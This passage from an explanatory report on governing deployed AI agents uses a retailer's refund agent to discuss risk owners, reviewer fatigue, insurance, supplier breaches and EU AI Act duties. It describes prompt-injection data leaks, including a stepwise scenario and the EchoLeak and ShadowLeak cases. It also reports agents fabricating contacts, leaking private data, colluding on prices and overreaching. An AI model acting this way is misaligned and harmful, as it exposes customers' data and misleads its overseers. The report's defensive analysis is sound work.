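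The case established that Air Canada owed Moffatt money, but not who inside the airline should have dealt with the problem. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue. Air Canada then offered a $200 coupon and fought the claim for another year. Apparently, nobody who knew about the problem had both the power and a reason to settle.

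### Dividing responsibility inside an organisation

Singapore's framework offers one way to divide the work. IMDA presents it as an illustration, since companies are organised differently:

| Group | Main responsibilities | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data and the process for escalating problems | Executives decide whether the agent may pay refunds at all |
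| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Engineers connect the agent to the order system |
| Security staff | Set basic protections, look for weaknesses and respond to attacks | An analyst revokes a stolen payment credential |
| Users | Complete training, follow the rules and report faults promptly | A clerk reports that the agent has stopped asking for photographs |

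Outside suppliers also have duties, and IMDA recommends that contracts with them cover security, performance and data protection. If a contract leaves gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the May update also separates the duties of platform providers from those of companies that provide finished systems or apps. This distinction helps a retailer that rents a model from one supplier and refund software from another.

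Under this division, the product team both builds and monitors the agent. This is a weakness because the team is the first responsible for finding faults that would embarrass it.

Banks deal with this problem through the "three lines" model. The Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, describes operational management as the first line, which owns and controls the risk. Risk and compliance staff are the second line and monitor how managers handle the risk. Internal audit is the third line. CRI's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* adds that the second line should challenge managers as well as help them, while auditors give an independent view without taking over management's job.

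At the retailer, the head of customer service would be the first line, and the finance department, which approves changes to the thresholds, would be the second. An auditor might reread 300 cases that the daily reviewers had marked as correct. Smaller companies can combine the first two lines, but Chartered IIA's *Explained* notes that financial regulators require a clear separation. In October 2026, Singapore's financial regulator issued guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Their oversight requirements take effect in October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

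The three lines make it harder for an owner to hide a problem, but they can also slow the response. A risk analyst who sees 40 wrong refunds in a day may write a report instead of stopping the agent, because stopping it is the first line's job. The retailer could let the second line pause the agent for a few hours and let the owner decide what happens next.

### Faults that fall between owners

Software companies usually make each team responsible for the component it builds. Iyer argues that this works when a component behaves the same way every time, changes only at known times, and does only things that can be traced to somebody's code. Agents meet none of these conditions, so no team is responsible for some of the faults.

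Three of the refund agent's earlier problems show how this happens. When the order system starts writing dates with the day first, its engineers notice nothing wrong, while customer service sees the agent refusing valid claims. When staff reject a $250 refund and the agent then pays the same customer $200, each step follows someone's rules, but nobody is responsible for the sequence. When the warehouse agent marks late parcels as lost, the warehouse loses nothing, and the refund agent is correct to pay for parcels marked as lost.

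Iyer proposes owners for tool interfaces, chains of actions and hand-offs between teams, as well as for the model and for changes that nobody announces:

| What needs an owner | Owner | Trigger | Power to contain the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | One owner per tool or group of tools | The tool's effect differs from its description | Disable the tool or fix its version |
| Chain of actions | The owner of the agent or workflow | A sequence has an effect outside the agent's task | Stop the run and isolate the workflow |
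| Hand-off between teams | An owner named jointly by both teams | The outputs vary more than usual | Roll back both sides together and correct their records |
| Model version | The model owner | Quality falls or behaviour drifts | Restore an earlier model after checking the effects on others |
| Unannounced changes | An owner for changes | Software detects a new model, prompt, tool or stored memory | Freeze the system or hold the change for review |

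The power to correct records on both sides is useful because restoring the warehouse's old agent only stops more parcels from being marked as lost by mistake. The retailer will still have paid for the ones already marked. Having both teams name the owner is riskier, since an owner who answers to both may need both to approve an action. The teams should at least agree in advance that the owner can stop the hand-off alone.

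Iyer's results come from a constructed model, not from observing teams. For each imagined failure, a team gets 0, 1 or 2 points each for how well it could detect, contain and escalate the failure, and a total of 2 or less counts as low. A team running autonomous agents scored low on five of 15 failures, while conventional teams and teams that kept people in charge of irreversible actions had no low scores. When Iyer gave the autonomous-agent team owners for tool interfaces, chains of actions and hand-offs, and changed nothing else, all five low scores disappeared.

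These results assume that teams running agents today have no named owners in those three places. Iyer states this assumption openly and shows that the main finding fails if it is false. The support for it is thin. Iyer asked three engineering managers whether they recognised the parts of the framework from their own work. They said yes in 90 of 94 individual ratings, but recognising a kind of failure does not show that nobody owned it. The model also gives the same credit for a diligent owner as for one who ignores every alert.

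Iyer adds public cases, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, a debt recovery system that treated estimates of people's average income as exact. The government raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. The estimates came from simple arithmetic, not AI, but the case shows how much harm one hand-off can do. An organisation can test the premise on itself with fairly little effort by asking who would have to act if the order system changed its date format tonight.

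### More cases than people can review

If the retailer tried to settle the matter by having staff approve all 2,000 daily cases, at two minutes each, the work would take about 67 hours a day, or nearly seven hours for each of ten reviewers. At $25 an hour, the reviews would cost about $1,670 a day, compared with $160 a day for the agent's ordinary mistakes. Each reviewer would see a wrong refund about once every five days, after approving about a thousand correct ones.

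The retailer's staff would probably miss some wrong refunds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had to approve an agent's actions let through 96 of the 238 that overreached, or 40%. If the retailer's staff did equally badly, ten reviewers would stop just over one wrong refund a day, worth about $95.

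However, the same experiment gives some support to approvals. In its initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they arose. Approval is an imperfect check, but replacing it with rules that users write themselves could let more overreach through.

Asking a reviewer for approval more often does not necessarily help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and approves a malicious one too. An attacker could exploit this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. For example, fraudsters could send the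 retailer a hundred genuine $210 claims before a false one.

Approval requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, someone who approves a command to run a script also approves whatever code the script contains.

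Longer explanations may not solve this, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user can reverse the action. It also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different approach, so the gap doesn't prove that they were checking for danger. But it suggests that the retailer would get more scrutiny by asking staff about an unusual batch of refunds as a whole than about each payment in it.

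Reviewers may also get worse at the job over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only watch an automated system lose the skills they need to correct it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important points. Their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation. Even so, a clerk who hasn't processed a refund for a year will probably be slower to notice a strange one. The retailer could have each reviewer settle a few cases by hand every week.

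### When an owner only takes the blame

The researcher Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Such a person faces the consequences but lacks the room to decide, so they meet only some of the conditions above.

The retailer could easily create one. Suppose a manager expects each clerk to approve 60 refunds an hour, and the clerk's screen shows only the amount and the agent's summary. A clerk then approves a $900 refund to a fraudster. The clerk's name will appear next to the payment in the records, but the clerk had one minute to decide and no access to the photographs. The manager who set the target and whoever designed the screen had more control over the result than the clerk did.

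Limiting a person's choices does not automatically shift blame to the AI or its developer. For *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI system limited overseers to six, four, two or one possible interventions. The number of options did not change how responsible participants considered the AI and its developer. The researchers conclude that oversight meant to prevent ethically bad outcomes must be designed to give overseers the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.

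An organisation can look for crumple zones before anything goes wrong by asking whether the owner has ever stopped the agent, how long that took and what happened to the owner afterwards. An owner whose boss criticised them for a false alarm will wait longer next time. Singapore's updated framework suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. A median approval time of three seconds is a bad sign, but a low override rate is harder to interpret, because a reviewer of a very accurate agent should rarely object.

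### What insurance could add

An insurer can pay for some of the harm, and it has a financial reason to check how well the organisation manages the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers test agents before covering them, set prices according to the results and safeguards, monitor the agents during use and investigate claims. It notes that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and its mark later became a test of whether equipment was insurable.

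The refund agent shows how insurance prices could encourage safeguards. The $60,000 daily cap cuts the average yearly cost of the rare fault that makes the agent pay $200 in every case from $146,000 to at most about $22,000. An insurer that understood the fault would have to charge at least its average cost, so the retailer would have a strong reason to adopt the cap. If the retailer could afford to lose $60,000, it might then leave the fault uninsured and buy cover for leaks of customers' data instead.

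Insurers can't yet do this well. They lack shared data on incidents, and past losses may be a poor guide because agents change so quickly. They also lack good ways to estimate losses that hit many customers at once. Three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one bad update could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

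Contracts are also unclear. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning it sat in existing policies that insurers had not priced for agents. Some insurers are now adding exclusions. Trout and colleagues themselves suggest excluding losses from failures at the companies that supply the models, because insurers can't currently bear them. Such an exclusion could leave the retailer uninsured against a bad model update, the failure it has most reason to fear. The retailer should check for this exclusion before relying on a policy.

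Trout and colleagues think a single company could get billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Several of them work for insurers, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in the market's growth. Even a good policy would only transfer money, so somebody at the retailer would still have to stop the agent.

### Owners for the refund agent

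The retailer could divide responsibility as follows:

| Risk | Owner | What the owner can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds and wrongful refusals | Head of customer service | Lower the limit, require approval or stop the agent |
| Faults in the order and payment tools | Head of IT | Disable a tool or restore its old version |
| False reports of lost parcels | Head of customer service, with the warehouse manager as deputy | Stop automatic refunds for lost parcels |
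| Leaked data and stolen credentials | Head of security | Revoke all the agent's access |
| Thresholds that are too loose | Head of finance | Reject a change or pause payments for four hours |
| Faults outside office hours | Duty manager on call | Stop the agent, but not restart it |

Each owner also needs a deputy to cover holidays and illness. When the head of customer service is appraised, the appraisal should count refunds wrongly refused as well as those wrongly given, and should not penalise stopping the agent when the decision was reasonable but turned out to be unnecessary.

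Nights need particular care because the agent works at the same speed while almost everyone is asleep. It handles about 830 cases between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Software should stop it at once for the most serious events, such as an email to an address that isn't on the open case. For other alerts, the duty manager could have 15 minutes to respond before payments pause automatically. The agent would handle about 21 cases in that time, so it could pay out at most about $4,200, or $200 to each customer.

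Only the head of customer service or the deputy should be able to restart the agent, since someone woken at 3 a.m. has a reason to decide that everything is fine and go back to sleep. If the agent stays off until morning, at worst about 830 customers wait a few hours for an answer. The retailer should rehearse the shutdown a few times a year by sending a false alert in the middle of the night and timing how long the agent takes to stop.

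## How far one organisation's control reaches

The retailer can rehearse stopping its own agent at 3 a.m., but it cannot repair its payment company's software or inspect a customer's agent. An assessment of the refund agent alone would cover its model, prompt and limits, but would miss much of the data the agent can gather inside the company, the suppliers it depends on and the other agents it deals with.

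### How data gets out

In ordinary software, programmers decide in advance which data each function reads, so an assessor can list the data flows. Iyer points out that an agent makes that choice while it runs, by choosing which tools to call. To find out what the agent exposed, an auditor has to reconstruct the steps it took, because a list of access rights shows only what it could have read.

Harmless items can also become sensitive in combination. One record shows that a customer bought an expensive television, and a delivery note asks the courier to leave parcels with a neighbour until the 14th. A burglar who had both, along with the address, would know which house is empty. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish seven states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted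 upon. They argue that traditional data governance covers only the first. The retailer's rules might protect the stored address but not the inference that the house is empty.

Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The refund agent meets all three, since it reads customer records, reads messages from strangers and sends email. It was approved to read only the open case's record, which kept the danger small.

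Suppose the retailer later relaxes that limit and lets the agent search past claims for signs of repeat fraud. A leak could then happen like this:

1. A fraudster opens a claim and includes text that the model mistakes for instructions.
2. The model requests a search for similar claims, which the agent now has permission to run.
3. The search returns other customers' names and addresses, and the harness passes them to the model.
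4. The model drafts a reply that contains some of these details.
5. The harness checks the recipient, finds that the address belongs to the open case, and sends the email.

The address check works as designed but doesn't help, because the fraudster is the customer on the open case.

The same leak could happen without a fraudster. Reid and colleagues explain that most models learn to talk to one user at a time and do not reliably track who may see what. They cite a study in which agents summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions. They also cite evidence that models get worse at withholding information as a conversation lengthens, so a test with a single exchange will probably understate the risk.

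The retailer could interrupt the leak at several points, and should keep evidence that each safeguard works:

| Safeguard | How it helps | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns only a count, such as "three similar claims" | Other customers' details never reach the model | A log of every field the search returned |
| The model writes placeholders, and separate software fills in the details | The software refuses details from another case | Tests that ask for another customer's name |
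| Each case starts with an empty context | Nothing carries over from the last customer | Pairs of test cases, with an invented detail in the first that must not appear in the second |
| A filter checks outgoing email | It blocks names and addresses from other records | The share of test emails with fake customers' details that it blocks |

The filter is the weakest of these. It can recognise a name, but probably not "the woman in the corner house who returned a sofa". An attacker can also keep rewording a request until something gets through, so a perfect score on 300 test emails is weaker evidence of protection against attackers than against accidental leaks. Returning only a count is much safer and loses little useful information, because the agent only needs to know whether to refer the claim to staff.

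### EchoLeak

The company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The flaw, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), let an outsider extract private data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. The employee did not have to click on anything. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, the data at risk included contracts, legal documents, internal messages and financial data.

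Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft's June advisory told customers they did not need to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. It also records two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. A company that holds an emergency review for any score above 9 would have held one if it relied on Microsoft's score, but not if it relied on the database's.

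The fix was convenient for customers, but they had been exposed for about four months after the report without a public warning, and they had little way to check the repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak as a case study and leaves open whether Copilot failed to detect that the hidden commands were malicious or detected this and followed them anyway. Investigators would need documents and change logs for Copilot's defences to judge the patch and measure the remaining risk. Without these, a customer can record in its risk register only that Microsoft fixed the flaw.

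Researchers demonstrated a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. An attack would have sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's monitoring might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported, and there is no evidence of a public campaign against users.

### Suppliers

Suppliers can expose data even when nobody attacks them. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's chats and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of subscribers to its Plus plan. The retailer faces this risk from the company that provides the model, the firm that sells the refund software, the payment company, and whoever maintains the connectors between them. Reid and colleagues note that organisations with no technical expertise can now buy agents, and may have nobody who can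 judge a supplier's assurances.

An advanced AI developer can still be vulnerable through its suppliers' software. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited third-party software for tasks such as administration and sales, not the Claude model. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems. It says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models.

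Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said that it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the exposed systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. It also reports that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to third-party tools.

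The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral calls it a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic benefits from a mild one. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. However, Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as calling the risk of connecting outside applications an enormous problem for everyone.

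Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, an assessment of its models would have missed this route. News reports also don't name the vendors, so other customers of the same software can't tell from the reports whether they had the same weakness.

Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix. The retailer could do the same only if it can manage without the software for a few days. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes NIST's AI framework as calling for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party systems. For the refund agent, such a process might mean telling customers to expect a delay while staff handle only urgent claims.

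A contract can give the retailer some of the information it lacks. It could ask each supplier for:

| Demand | What the retailer could do with it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of changes to the model, its filters or a tool's interface | Rerun its 3,000 test cases before the change | Urgent security fixes cannot wait |
| Logs of what the agent read and sent, including on the supplier's servers | Investigate a leak that its own monitoring cannot see | The supplier decides what its systems record |
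| Notice of a breach or serious fault within 24 hours, then an account of the cause and the fix | Revoke credentials first and study the details later | A supplier cannot report a breach it has not noticed |
| A list of the supplier's own suppliers | Find out whether two tools depend on the same company | The list goes out of date |

A large bank can probably negotiate most of this, while a small retailer may have to accept standard terms. The retailer can still decide which data and credentials each supplier gets. If the refund software never receives customers' birthdays, a breach of that software can't reveal them.

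### Three tiers of governance

Suppliers at least have a contract with the retailer. Some of the agents that affect it may belong to organisations with which it has no agreement at all. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their report at the Gradient Institute, sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Example of a failure | Safeguard | Who can act |
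|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular:** one organisation governs every agent | Agents treat another agent's invention as fact | Label shared files with their source | The organisation |
| **Federated:** several organisations follow shared rules | Sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices | Watch prices across all sellers and suspend suspicious agents | The marketplace, with data from its members |
| **Open:** no central authority | Public posts carry instructions aimed at agents | Have an agent with no permissions paraphrase outside text first | Each organisation for itself, and platforms and standards bodies for the source |

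The singular tier can still go badly wrong. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat, four agents were organising an event in mid-2025 when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took this as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who had created the file, and from what, would have helped people and agents recognise that it was empty.

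In the federated tier, no participant controls the whole system. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. They were not language models, but language-model agents have produced the same pattern in simulations. A seller that examined its own agent alone might see only sensible reactions to competitors' prices.

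Reid and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours. One user made 60 duplicate posts. The count does not show how many agents obeyed. Another disclosure found that anyone could edit existing posts, so a post could become malicious after an organisation had checked it. Reid and colleagues introduce planted instructions in the federated tier, but these attacks are harder to control in an open environment, where an attacker who loses one identity can often return with another.

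### When customers send their own agents

The refund agent starts in the singular tier because the retailer governs the only agent involved. Then some customers start making claims through AI browsers or personal assistants. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place a system in the singular tier because they assume a person is on the other side. If a customer's agent is signed in and the retailer can rely on the customer to follow its terms, the case belongs in the federated tier. Otherwise, it belongs in the open tier.

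Reid and colleagues also say that an organisation enters a new tier by choosing to operate there. That is hard to reconcile with this example, in which the retailer has changed nothing and may not know that its customers have changed anything.

The change matters because software can keep resubmitting a claim long after most people would give up. Suppose the refund agent accepts 2% of false claims, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once has a 2% chance of success, while an agent that tries 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The real figure would be lower if the refund agent refuses for a fixed reason, such as a missing photograph, but higher if the customer's agent learns from each refusal. The retailer can remove most of this advantage by having staff handle any further claim on an order after the first refusal.

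A customer's agent might also propose continuing the conversation on another service. If the refund agent agreed, it would be working outside the retailer's logs and limits. The security company Zenity Labs showed the danger by planting instructions that made an OpenClaw assistant accept an attacker's messages over Telegram. To prevent this, the harness should allow connections only to approved services and treat any link from a customer as text.

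Banning customers' agents would be hard to enforce and would inconvenience people with honest claims. The retailer could instead offer agents a separate channel, where each must identify the customer's account, accept the terms and stay within a limit on claims. This would bring cooperative agents into the federated tier. The others would still use the ordinary chat window, so the retailer would have to keep treating messages there as untrusted.

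### Risks with no owner inside the retailer

The retailer can enter outside risks in the same register as wrong refunds, with evidence, a threshold and an owner for each:

| Risk | Evidence | Threshold and response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals another customer's details | Fake customer records planted in the database | One fake record in an outgoing email stops all email | Head of security |
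| Someone breaks into a supplier's software | Notices from the supplier; unusual use of its credentials | A confirmed breach cuts the connection within an hour | Head of IT |
| Customers' agents repeat refused claims | Number of claims per order | More than 100 repeat claims a day, or 5% of cases, triggers a new assessment | Head of customer service |
| A model update causes errors at many companies | The daily sample; reports from other deployers | Two wrong refunds in 300, or a credible report, brings back staff approval | Head of customer service, for the retailer's own losses |
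| Pricing agents across a marketplace settle on high prices | Prices and margins across all sellers | The marketplace would have to set one | Nobody at the retailer |

The risk in the last row cannot have a true owner inside the retailer, because nobody there can see or stop the other sellers' agents. The retailer would also profit from the high prices, so anyone it appointed as owner would have a reason not to look for the problem. It can and should monitor its own pricing agent, but the wider risk belongs to the marketplace. The retailer also cannot remove malicious posts from a public site, or prevent someone from combining the retailer's leaked data with another company's.

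The register should still list these risks, because leaving them out would make the retailer's residual risk look smaller than it is. Each entry should name both the outside body that could act and the person who limits the retailer's own exposure. Naming an employee as the owner of the whole risk would create another crumple zone, with that employee blamed for failures they could not fully control.

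### Many companies, one model

If 1,000 retailers used the same refund agent and model, and the bad update described earlier reached all of them, one case in fifty would go wrong at each. Together they would lose $3.2 million a day, and each could still need about two days to notice even if its risk owner did everything right.

Using several models helps less than one might expect because they can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The false belief spread among the agents in AI Village even though they came from several companies. A backup model also needs its own tests and approval, or in an emergency the retailer will switch to an agent it knows little about. For a small company, a rehearsed return to manual work may be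 a better backup.

Depending on one supplier also has an advantage, because a single repair can reach everyone, as it did with EchoLeak. But the supplier has to know about a fault before it can repair it, and deployers may be the first to notice.

If the 1,000 retailers pooled their daily reviews, they would have 100,000 checked cases a day instead of the 100 each has alone. The bad update would raise the number of wrong refunds in that pool from about 100 a day to about 2,000. With reviews spread over an eight-hour day, the retailers would find about 250 wrong refunds in the first hour instead of 12 or 13, so they could respond the same morning.

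Companies don't yet have a system for sharing reports of agent failures. Reid and colleagues find that public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor record harms only once they become public, which favours dramatic cases like the Replit deletion. Companies discover many subtler failures internally and keep quiet about them to protect their reputations. A shared report could give the model version, the tools involved, what went wrong, how the company noticed and what fixed it, without identifying customers. In a comparable 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data.

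Pooling also requires companies to count the same things as failures. One retailer may record a refund without a photograph as wrong, while another records it as generous. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a standard set of terms for AI security ninth for cost-effectiveness. Agreed definitions of failure would serve a similar purpose.

Incident sharing has limits even when companies cooperate. Someone has to suffer the first failure before others can learn from it, and attackers can use a detailed report to learn about a flaw before the supplier fixes it. Reporting confidentially to the supplier and other deployers first, then publishing after the fix, would reduce that danger. The number of reports would also be a poor measure of risk, since a company that reports ten incidents may be looking harder than one that reports none.

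## What the law requires after deployment

The law can require companies to report their agents' failures, which they seldom do voluntarily. It can also require an organisation to monitor an agent, keep its logs and stop using it when something goes wrong. Which duties apply depends on what the agent does, where its users live and, in the European Union, dates that legislators changed in July 2026.

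### Which agents are high-risk in the EU

Most of the continuing duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that an outside body must assess before sale. Others are intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas. According to the law firm Cooley, these include employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure.

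The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because paying refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses. The July amendments (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) also clarify that a tool used only for service efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The agent could become high-risk if it also decided which customers could pay in instalments, because it would then be judging their creditworthiness, which is on the list. Evaluating workers is also on the list, so an AI system that scored clerks on how carefully they check refunds could be high-risk too. The retailer can avoid this by counting planted errors in a spreadsheet instead of using an AI system.

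The Act classifies agents more by their purpose than by their authority. A tool that ranks applicants for a part-time job is covered by the high-risk rules even if it cannot spend money, but the refund agent, which can pay out $60,000 a day, is not. That makes sense for a law meant to protect people's rights as well as their safety, but the retailer shouldn't use the legal category as its own measure of risk.

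Two lighter duties apply if the refund agent serves customers in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, and Cooley notes that the July amendments did not postpone this. This duty applies to the "provider", which is roughly the Act's term for a developer. A retailer that has an agent built and runs it under its own name can itself be the provider. The retailer must also take steps to help its staff understand AI, though it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

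### Duties that continue during use

Suppose the retailer also buys an agent that screens job applications, which would normally be high-risk. The main continuing duties would be:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Reassess risks throughout the system's life, including foreseeable misuse |
| Oversight and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Assign competent people, watch the system and suspend it if it presents a risk |
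| Logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, with notice from the deployer | Report to the authorities, investigate and correct the fault |

Article 9 requires something close to continuous assessment. It describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" with regular review, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers must feed what they learn from monitoring back into that process. The law firm CMS explains that this monitoring should reveal any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it should also cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A provider that tested its hiring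 agent in isolation would therefore have to consider what happens when applicants use their own agents to write applications.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The people who oversee the system need competence, training, authority and support, much like the risk owner described earlier. If the retailer has reason to think the hiring agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly tell the supplier and the authority. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

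One weakness is that the deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the supplier's instructions recommend only "regular review", the retailer can probably comply without deciding how many errors are too many. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy this monitoring duty by following their existing internal governance rules.

### Reporting serious incidents

Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If a hiring agent systematically rejected older applicants, that could count as such a breach.

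The retailer would have to tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

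While investigating, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. Engineers may want to patch the prompt and see whether the problem disappears, but doing so could break this rule. It is safer to stop the agent, save a copy of its model version, prompt, settings and logs, and experiment on the copy.

### The dates now in force

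Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Articles 9, 25 and 26.

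The amendments did not change the start date of Articles 72 and 73, which is 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert treats both as already applying to AI in some regulated products. But the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply yet, so it is unclear what a provider would have to monitor or report today. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027. A maker of medical software should take legal advice now, while a company with a hiring agent can reasonably plan for December 2027.

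Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, even though a system's risks can change while its design stays the same.

### When a modification makes the deployer responsible

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment.

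CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses examples of such changes. CERRE is a European think tank, and the series that includes this paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strictly regulators read these rules. In one example, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. CERRE thinks this is likely a substantial modification.

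Smaller changes are harder to classify. For example, HR might adjust the scoring weights on the supplier's settings page, or the supplier might replace the underlying model. The classification depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated the change. The Act lets providers of systems that keep learning define some changes in advance, much as the FDA does for medical devices. Providers therefore have some choice over what the first assessment covers. A broad assessment costs more at the start but makes later updates easier.

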